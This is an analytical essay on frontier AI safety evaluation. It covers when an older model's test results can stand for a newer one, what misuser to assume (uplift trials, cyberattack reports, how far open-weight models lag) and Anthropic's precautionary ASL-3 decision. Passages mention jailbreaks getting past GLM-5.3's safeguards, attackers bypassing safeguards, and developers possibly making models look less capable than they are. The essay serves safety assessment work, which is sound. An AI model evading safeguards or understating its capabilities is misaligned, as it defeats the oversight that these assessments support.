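Both slopes are invented. If the developer needs stronger safeguards once a model succeeds half the time, a fourfold step is comfortably safe with the shallow slope and slightly too large with the steep one. A step size is therefore of little use until somebody has estimated the slope for the capability being assessed.

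To estimate the slope, a developer would need success rates on the same tasks for several models from one family that differ in training computation but have the same later training, tools and token budget. The developer would also need many attempts per model. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%. With the steep slope, a true rate of 25% would become 87%. Ten successes in 200 attempts would narrow the range for the starting rate to between 2.4% and 9%.

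Even a well-measured trend describes only how earlier models improved. The developer still has to assume that the next model will follow it, and recent models have often exceeded it.

### The Mythos Preview jump

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

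Some commentators had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons, and both are problems for a continuity rule. First, models already scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks the commentators relied on, so the stronger model could not show its advantage. The gap became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Second, some testers had used an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. If results can fail to carry over between two versions of one model, a shared name is not evidence of a small difference in capability.

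The evidence of a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing software with Mythos Preview included up to $100 million in credits, so the increase may reflect more searching. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. A continuity rule should therefore apply to each capability separately, because two closely related skills may have improved at quite different rates in the same release.

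Not everyone counts Mythos Preview as a break in the trend. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model's abilities are about what one would expect given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was itself effectively a break. If that is right, a rule that tracked training computation could have flagged the model for full testing in advance, while one that only counted months would have missed the change.

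IAPS's policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already showed sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump when Anthropic released it in February 2026. So precursors did appear before the more dangerous model, as the plan for early warnings assumes. But the clearest one came only about two months before that model, which is little time to build new safeguards.

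### Other surprises in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later crossed Critical, the top threshold on the company's own scale of cyber risk. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on a company website, lists its benchmark results. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not reached that threshold. This 12-point rise matters more than it would on most benchmarks because, according to Epoch AI, ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60–70% of its flaws permit the required attack. If the ceiling is 65%, Astra exploited about two-thirds of the flaws it could have, and GPT-5.6 Sol just under half.

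On some tests, earlier scores give almost nothing to extrapolate from. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1% on its interactive reasoning puzzles, all of which humans could solve. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. Developers may have trained their models on this kind of puzzle after the test came out. That would make the rise less informative about general ability, but a developer could similarly train a model to do well at a dangerous skill, perhaps without meaning to.

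Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast, which was more bullish than most, put the best score on FrontierMath at 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

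Barnett and Thiergart complained in 2024 that capability forecasts had no track record. The short record since then suggests that a developer who extends a trend to an untested model should expect the result to be too low more often than too high, and should add a margin. For Mythos Preview, a margin of seven months of trend progress would have covered the central estimate, and 13 months would have covered the top of Epoch AI's interval. Both figures come from a single case, so they are little more than starting points.

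### Measuring the step by computation or time

Anthropic's earlier policy had the most fully specified threshold for a new assessment, which was a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. A fourfold rise meant that the pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as it would have with four times the training computation. Anthropic measured the other improvements by elapsed time because it had no better way to measure them.

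The policy measured the step from the last model that had been through a comprehensive assessment. If a developer instead compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, three successive threefold increases would all pass, and the last model would have 27 times the effective compute of the one with test results. The policy also let the company set a smaller step when a model was just below a threshold, which seems sensible given the worked example.

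Whether the fourfold rise in effective compute or the six-month limit came first depended on how fast effective compute was growing. If it grows ninefold a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit applies first. If it grows 81-fold a year, a fourfold rise takes less than four months, and the six-month limit alone would allow a ninefold increase between assessments.

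Reasoning training has made computation a worse measure of how much two models differ. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities with little change in pretraining, as the difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows. The comparison also depends on how much computation the models use while answering, because two models could perform similarly on a small budget but very differently on a large one. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* describes a benchmark on which GPT-5.5's gains began to flatten shortly after 100,000 output tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol still seemed far from levelling off.

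A comparison between models therefore needs a stated token budget. In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says company safety policies often don't specify one. Brown also thinks current models have large unexplored abilities.

Tools cause a similar problem because they can improve a model without new training. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed produced a larger gain than Anthropic's fourfold step. Adding a better tool to an old model may therefore improve on it more than training a slightly larger model would, even though the old model's weights stay the same.

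### Benchmark equality and the doubling test

A developer could avoid these problems by comparing the models' abilities directly and carrying results over only when the new model scores no higher than the old one. The EU's Code of Practice does this in its test for "similarly safe or safer" models. This comparison covers every source of improvement, including reinforcement learning and tools, if testers use them. But it fails on saturated benchmarks, as the comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 showed. A benchmark should therefore count as evidence of equal ability only if the older model scored well below the ceiling.

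Anthropic's current policy includes a different kind of measure, the pace of progress across models. One way to meet its threshold for automated research is for AI capabilities to advance at double the normal rate, making two years of baseline progress in one. If the baseline is a ninefold effective increase each year, double the rate is an 81-fold increase, not 18-fold. The rate must be double both what the company would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the change.

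Anthropic wrote this as a test for dangerous acceleration, but meeting it would also be a good reason to suspend the continuity rule, because a rule calibrated on past models is least reliable when the pace changes. The test would be slow, however. With those figures, effective compute would grow threefold in a quarter at the doubled rate and 1.7-fold at the normal rate, both within a fourfold step. The test also concerns aggregate capabilities, so it could miss a jump confined to exploit development. A continuity rule should leave out the requirement about automation, which is irrelevant to whether old test results still apply.

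### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI published its own loss measurements and suggested that the industry use them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI progress comes mainly from models that predict text better, so developers should compare their models' perplexity. It proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

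The limits are meant to slow development, not to decide which tests a developer can skip, but perplexity could also serve as a distance measure for the continuity rule. It captures better algorithms and data as well as more computation, and it keeps changing after benchmark scores have topped out. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on a logarithmic scale where lower is better, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

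Perplexity is seriously limited as an early warning because it doesn't indicate which abilities to expect at the next level. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and he adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

Perplexity also misses much of the progress that reinforcement learning brings. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's perplexity measurements changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A rule with a small perplexity step might have treated the two models as close together. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, which may have distorted the comparison, but better measurement seems unlikely to remove the problem.

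Ivanov's regression gives an idea of how quickly results would go out of date. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. If a continuity rule tolerated a 3-point difference, results for a model would expire after about five months even if perplexity had not changed. The period may be shorter for closed models. The Claude Sonnets in the table gained 10 points in about eight months at almost the same loss, though that gain was measured on Anthropic's version of the index.

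Results are harder to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not difficult, and Ivanov's analysis did so. According to oaoage, Kaplan still considers only the slopes comparable between companies, because each company measures loss with its own code. A continuity rule relies less on such comparisons than a common limit does, since it usually compares models from the same developer.

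Developers could also manipulate perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that somebody could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would have terrible perplexity on ordinary text. A developer under a perplexity limit, or one trying to stay within a continuity step, would want its models to look less capable than they are. Kaplan adds that a limit might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

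### When to test again

The evidence supports using an older model's results for the next model when the changes are small and add no new training in a relevant skill, as long as the older model was well below the threshold. General ability has followed fairly smooth trends, and a minor update is unlikely to change average results over many tasks by much. The evidence doesn't support a general presumption that one flagship model resembles the last, because Mythos Preview was too far off the trend and o3 was too far above other models with the same loss.

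Since each distance measure misses something, a rule should use several and require fresh tests when any one of them is exceeded.

| Trigger | Why the other measures could miss it |
|---|---|
| Effective compute has risen fourfold since the last fully tested model, or less if that model was near a threshold | Scores on saturated benchmarks may not change |
| The developer has added reinforcement learning or fine-tuning in a relevant field | Pretraining loss may stay the same |
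| Users will get new tools or a much larger token budget | The weights may be identical |
| Six months have passed since the last full test | Small improvements accumulate, including ones outside the company |
| A relevant score exceeds its forecast range, or a benchmark tops out | A single skill can jump while the average does not |
| Overall progress has doubled in speed | Each individual step may still look small |

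The fourfold and six-month figures come from Anthropic's old policy, and no experiment shows that they are right. They are reasonable for now because a larger step would require trend slopes for dangerous capabilities, and nobody has published any.

Almost every major release would set off at least one of these triggers, so the rule would mainly cover compressed versions and minor updates. Even for those, a developer should run the cheap automated tests and skip only the expensive parts, such as trials with human participants.

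Results that show danger should carry over to the next model more easily than results that show safety. If a model has crossed a threshold, its developer should presume that the successor has too, however much the two models differ, until tests show otherwise, because needless safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones.

To qualify for a longer step, a developer could publish a 90% forecast range for each relevant score before testing each new model, and have an outside group check the results. Ten forecasts with one miss would be modest evidence that the developer understands its own trend. If a result lands above the range on a skill close to its threshold, the developer should immediately lose the longer step for that skill, because this is the most important error for the rule to prevent.

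## Human trials and field reports: how competent an adversary to assume

Test scores alone don't show how dangerous a model would be in public hands, because that also depends on who uses it. A student with a free account and a professional team with its own copy of the weights can get very different results from the same model. The adversary rule specifies in advance which kind of user assessors should assume. The evidence for that choice comes from trials that measure how much AI helps people and from reports of what attackers have done with it.

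### The parts of an adversary

An assessor who writes only "a malicious user" leaves six things open.

| Part | What the rule has to fix |
|---|---|
| Skill | Knowledge of the subject and, separately, skill at getting good work out of AI |
| Money | The budget for equipment, staff and computation |
| Time | Days, months or years |
| Team size | The number of people, and how much of the work AI agents do for them |
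| Access | The public product, the product with its safeguards bypassed, or the weights |
| Persistence | Whether the adversary gives up after a failed attempt or a banned account |

Existing definitions describe the adversary only in part. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, developed by a "well-resourced team", for example a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the world-class specialist that such a team would otherwise need to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred. Both definitions specify the adversary's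 skill, and the second also specifies money, but neither specifies a time limit or how persistent the adversary is.

RAND defined attackers by their resources in its 2024 study of how to protect model weights from theft.

| RAND's category | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One capable individual | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | One capable individual | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
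| Crime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state institution, standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Leading state institution, top priority | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND pairs each category with a security level that should stop most such attackers. Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth level for its higher biology threshold, and the thief described in the EU's Code of Practice closely resembles RAND's crime syndicate. But these categories describe people who steal models, and a group that could never break into a developer's servers may still be able to misuse the developer's product.

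AI is also making headcounts and budgets harder to interpret. In 2025 a Chinese-backed group used Claude to run a series of cyberattacks. According to ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, AI agents carried out 80–90% of each operation, and people intervened at only four to six key points per intrusion. If those percentages measure labour, one operator could do the work of five to ten.

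Computation is cheap as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts one long attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. RAND's amateur could therefore afford about 12 attempts with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost of a working exploit built with another open-weight model at roughly $1,000. A rule that limits the adversary's budget should therefore state what the money buys and be updated as prices fall.

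### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a real biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers ran the trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI and then had 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory, with no technical guidance from staff.

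The participants worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three of the middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

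That interval is too wide to rule out a dangerous effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise novices' success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

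More sensitive measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and people with AI succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers added a model that pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

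An assessor could reasonably use either the central estimate, 1.42, or the upper end of that interval, 2.62. If the number of attempts and everything else stay the same, the number of additional successes is proportional to the ratio minus one, so the upper end implies almost four times as many additional successes as the central estimate.

### Why another trial found a large effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted.

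Both trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the most likely explanation for their different results is that one required laboratory work. A model can explain how to choose a reagent, but it is less good at conveying what healthy cells look like or how to handle them without contamination. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

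The computer-based result also comes from a less rigorous study. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks. A few participants found published questions from two of the test sets online. These weaknesses cast doubt on the exact figure, but probably not on the direction of the effect.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to the company's decision to adopt stricter safeguards. But earlier uplift studies were very small, some with eight to ten participants.

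Both 2026 trials found that novices use AI badly. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. An adversary who is good at using AI could therefore get more help from the same model, so the table of parts lists that skill separately.

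Neither trial tested people who have good laboratory technique but lack a specialist's knowledge. They might gain more from AI in a laboratory than novices do, because AI would supply the knowledge they lack and poor technique would not limit them. But experience doesn't guarantee a benefit. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them.

### How long a null result lasts

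Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They are right, because models have since improved and skilled users might have done better with the same models.

Under the six-month limit suggested earlier for the continuity rule, the trial's result would have expired four days after the paper came out on February 18, 2026. Some causes of failure will last longer than others. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and reagents, which better models or specialised biology tools could quickly correct. Learning to handle cells takes practice, and a better chatbot will probably not change this as fast.

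The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one process. The real undertaking is therefore harder than the trial, but this is true with or without AI, so it doesn't show that uplift would be smaller.

An assessor in late 2026 can use the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is weak evidence about current models and almost no evidence about trained users. A developer relying on such a result for a new model would need a larger trial. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, over four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Counting completed steps, as they did in their secondary analysis, would reduce that number.

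### What attackers have been doing

Cyberattacks provide far more field evidence than biology. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the increase largely to widely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

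The NCSC also said that the weaknesses under attack were not new and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would lack. But it still described an "uplift in capability", because the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts more speed, scale and efficiency, with little change in what attackers want. For the adversary rule, this suggests that AI has so far increased attackers' speed and persistence more than the skill seen in attacks, so an assessor who looked only for new kinds of attack would have missed the increase.

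Counts of reported breaches are harder to interpret. Suppose a regulator that used to receive 200 reports a month receives 800 in half a month, an eightfold rise in the daily rate. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but a count of reports can't show how many. One flaw in a widely used product could also lead to hundreds of reports.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how hard it is to establish AI's role even in one heavily investigated case. The FBI blamed North Korea. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes the exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that AI makes hacking "so much easier now".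 The security executive Ori Segal disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, arguing that the only new element was the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's account seems closer to the evidence, since Zhao's remark is about hacking in general and the experts' belief is about North Korea's usual habits. Either way, the theft is weak evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how the attackers would have done without AI, but it is better evidence of persistence. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) summarises the company's account that the attackers spent months getting into its systems, so a rule that gave the adversary only a few days would have excluded them.

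### Why reported attackers are an unreliable sample

Incident reports include only the attacks that somebody noticed, investigated and disclosed. According to the NCSC, current AI hacking tools are easy to detect, though future ones may not be. Careful attackers are therefore probably underrepresented. Suppose skilled attackers carry out 20% of attacks, and defenders detect 10% of those and 50% of the rest. Skilled attackers would then account for only about 5% of detected attacks.

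AI developers have a different blind spot. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, reviewing Anthropic's first year of threat intelligence, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may use open models or another provider to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

Even within one company's data, it is hard to tell how dangerous someone is. Anthropic found that the riskiness of people's actions was related to the techniques they asked about, but not to the product they used to reach its models. The company expects the techniques to become a weaker indicator as more people ask for the same ones, and thinks the software attackers build around a model will become a better one. Basing the assumed adversary on past requests could therefore underestimate attackers' skill.

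For some targets the bias may be in the opposite direction. Computer Weekly quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that three-quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on Britain's critical infrastructure could be traced to hostile states. Governments investigate such attacks thoroughly, so they may identify states as the source more often than they do for other attacks. The figure covers all attacks, with or without AI, but it is still a good reason not to assume an amateur attacker when the harm is an attack on a power grid.

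Incident data also omits most failed attacks, because victims rarely report them. Without knowing how many attacks failed, with and without AI, an assessor cannot estimate how much AI raises the chance of success. Trials measure that effect directly, but with volunteers doing safe tasks. Field reports are therefore most useful for setting a minimum, since a rule should assume attackers at least as well resourced and persistent as those already seen. A lack of reports about a stronger group is not evidence that no such group exists, particularly in biology, where assessors should not wait for a series of incidents to learn from.

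### When an access assumption expires

A developer that keeps its weights private can assume for a while that attackers must go through its product, where it can monitor requests and ban accounts. Eventually somebody publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, and attackers can use that instead. AISI describes the interval before this happens as time for defenders to prepare.

Several groups have estimated how long that interval is.

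| Estimate | Subject | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests. AISI used different tests and an earlier model, GLM-5.2,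 so the two cybersecurity estimates for 2026 don't show that the gap has widened again.

The gap appears to be smaller for general ability, both in Epoch AI's average and in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Each capability therefore needs its own estimate. There is less evidence for biology. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks.

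Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building exploits on its own. Simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3's cybersecurity skills the strongest of any open-weight model.

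The two models that recently completed AISI's hardest simulated attack illustrate what this means for an access assumption. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported the result on December 1. Counting from that date, if open models stay six to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability by June or July 2027. If the lag is only four months, that could happen in April. These dates are rough, because AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps on schedule.

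An assumption about model access should therefore have an expiry date. Four months would be a cautious choice for cybersecurity, and assessors could extend it after checking that no downloadable model had caught up. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC expects most attackers outside the leading groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, which is a reason to track open models closely.

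When the assumption expires, the developer's safeguards become less valuable because attackers can use another model instead. By the earlier calculation for rival models, the break-even point rises from 2% to 4% if an equivalent model becomes downloadable after six months, and to 6% if it does so after four.

Assessors measure uplift against existing tools, which now include other AI models, and updating this baseline too readily can hide growth in the total risk. Suppose each new model makes attackers 1.3 times as likely to succeed as they would be with the model they could already download. No single release looks alarming, but after five rounds attackers are 3.7 times as likely to succeed as at the start. Anthropic's higher biology threshold avoids this problem by comparing against a fixed point, such as a world with only the best models of 2023. Assessors need that fixed comparison to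 see how much the total risk has grown. They also need the comparison with current tools to judge what a particular safeguard would still achieve.

A developer that intends to publish its weights should make the strictest access assumption from the start. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues, describes how the company fine-tuned the larger model, as a capable misuser might, to be as good as possible at biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both fields, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models.

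This is stronger evidence about skilled misusers than a trial with novices, because the testers had the weights, expertise and a lot of compute. But it measured what the model could do, not how much it would help a person in a laboratory, and it couldn't include techniques invented since.

### Three versions of the rule

The rule could assume a typical user, the most capable plausible misuser, or a state-level team. The typical user is the easiest to study because researchers can recruit novices. Assuming a typical user would be reasonable if harm came mainly from large numbers of ordinary people, but it fails when a small minority does most of the damage. The Binance theft and the infrastructure attacks suggest that this is common in cybersecurity.

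A state-level team is a realistic adversary to assume for weight theft and attacks on infrastructure. Assuming one may be misleading when measuring uplift, because a state already has specialists and may have good models of its own. The model being assessed would then seem to add little, and every restriction on a public product could look futile.

The most capable plausible misuser is somewhere in between, for example a small professional team with criminal or terrorist aims. Such a team can recognise a useful answer but may lack a specialist or the staff for a large operation. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, is also concerned about "sufficiently-skilled" people using AI.

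The invented figures below show how this middle group can matter most.

| Adversary | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with it | Damage per success | Added damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | $10 million | $20 million |
| Small professional team | 50 | 5% | 15% | $100 million | $500 million |
| State-level team | 5 | 60% | 65% | $500 million | $125 million |

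If a better model raised the typical user's success rate to 6%, typical users would add $590 million and overtake the professionals. Assessors who start with the professional team should also check whether novices can now do the whole task with AI, because novices far outnumber professionals.

A usable default for misuse might look like this:

| Part | Default |
|---|---|
| Skill | In cybersecurity, three to ten years' experience, which AISI calls "practitioner" level; in biology, a recent PhD; in both, competence at using AI |
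| Team size | Ten people, plus AI agents |
| Time | Six months |
| Money | $1 million, including computation at current prices |
| Access | The developer's product with safeguards bypassed; the weights as well if the developer publishes them, or those of any comparable downloadable model |
| Persistence | The team opens new accounts and keeps trying until its time or money runs out |

The team size, time and money roughly match those of the thief in the EU's Code of Practice, and no experiment produced these figures. A developer that must protect its weights from ten professionals has little reason to assume that only amateurs will misuse its product. The Code already requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities as well as the misusers in their scenarios could, and fixing the adversary would stop signatories from choosing a weak one.

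In the computer-based biology trial, 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite safeguards, which supports presuming that the team can bypass them. A developer could rebut this presumption by letting an outside team with the same skills, time and money try to get past its safeguards. If the outside team fails, assessors can evaluate the product with its safeguards in place until the access assumption expires.

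Assuming that the adversary is a typical user, rather than someone more skilled, should require evidence that more skilled people gain little from the model. A lack of reported incidents should not be enough. A trial would have to include both groups and rule out any uplift above a stated limit. If the limit were a 1.5-fold increase, the upper end of the confidence interval would have to be below 1.5. The laboratory trial would not qualify, because the upper end of its interval was 2.62.

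Assuming a state-level team instead of a weaker one should require a specific reason, such as a target that states have attacked before, a capability that no other available model has, or a warning from an intelligence agency. Developers often can't see the intelligence behind such a warning, so a government that wants them to prepare for an attack by a state should specify the team size, budget and access to assume, even if it keeps its sources secret.

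## Case records: capabilities presumed before they were shown

Assessors may not know whether a model has a dangerous capability because a test gave an unclear result, or because nobody ran a test. These two situations call for different presumptions, though people often confuse them. Suppose 10% of models at some level have the capability, and a test comes out unclear for 60% of the models that have it and 20% of those that don't. An unclear result then raises the probability that a model has the capability from 10% to 25%, while the probability stays at 10% if nobody runs the test.

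In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each got unclear biology results for a model and applied stronger safeguards without having shown that the model needed them. Late in 2026, the two companies disclosed that their models could find new flaws in the cryptography that protects the internet, a capability that few published test lists had covered.

### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, the lower of Anthropic's weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below it not to need the stronger protections called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model had still improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold, so it decided to give its next leading model ASL-3 protections even if nobody had established that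 the model needed them.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, and noted that such questions take longer to settle as models approach a threshold. It did rule out the need for ASL-4. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release, did not approach the ASL-3 threshold.

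Anthropic gave two reasons for acting early. It wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice to get them right. Both reasons would hold even if Opus 4 turned out to be harmless.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid people who reported jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) and exempted some vetted organisations from certain blocks. More than 100 security controls protected the weights. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that stealing such large files would take long enough for someone to notice.

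Anthropic kept testing Opus 4 and said it "may remove or adjust" the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It set no deadline for deciding and did not specify what result would be enough.

Anthropic also left it unclear whether its policy required ASL-3 or only permitted it. In its announcement, Anthropic described the policy as allowing a higher standard than the company was sure it needed, but also as requiring that standard for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Under the second description, an unclear result was enough to make ASL-3 compulsory, so Anthropic already had a rule that presumed the capability present until testers ruled it out.

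### ChatGPT agent

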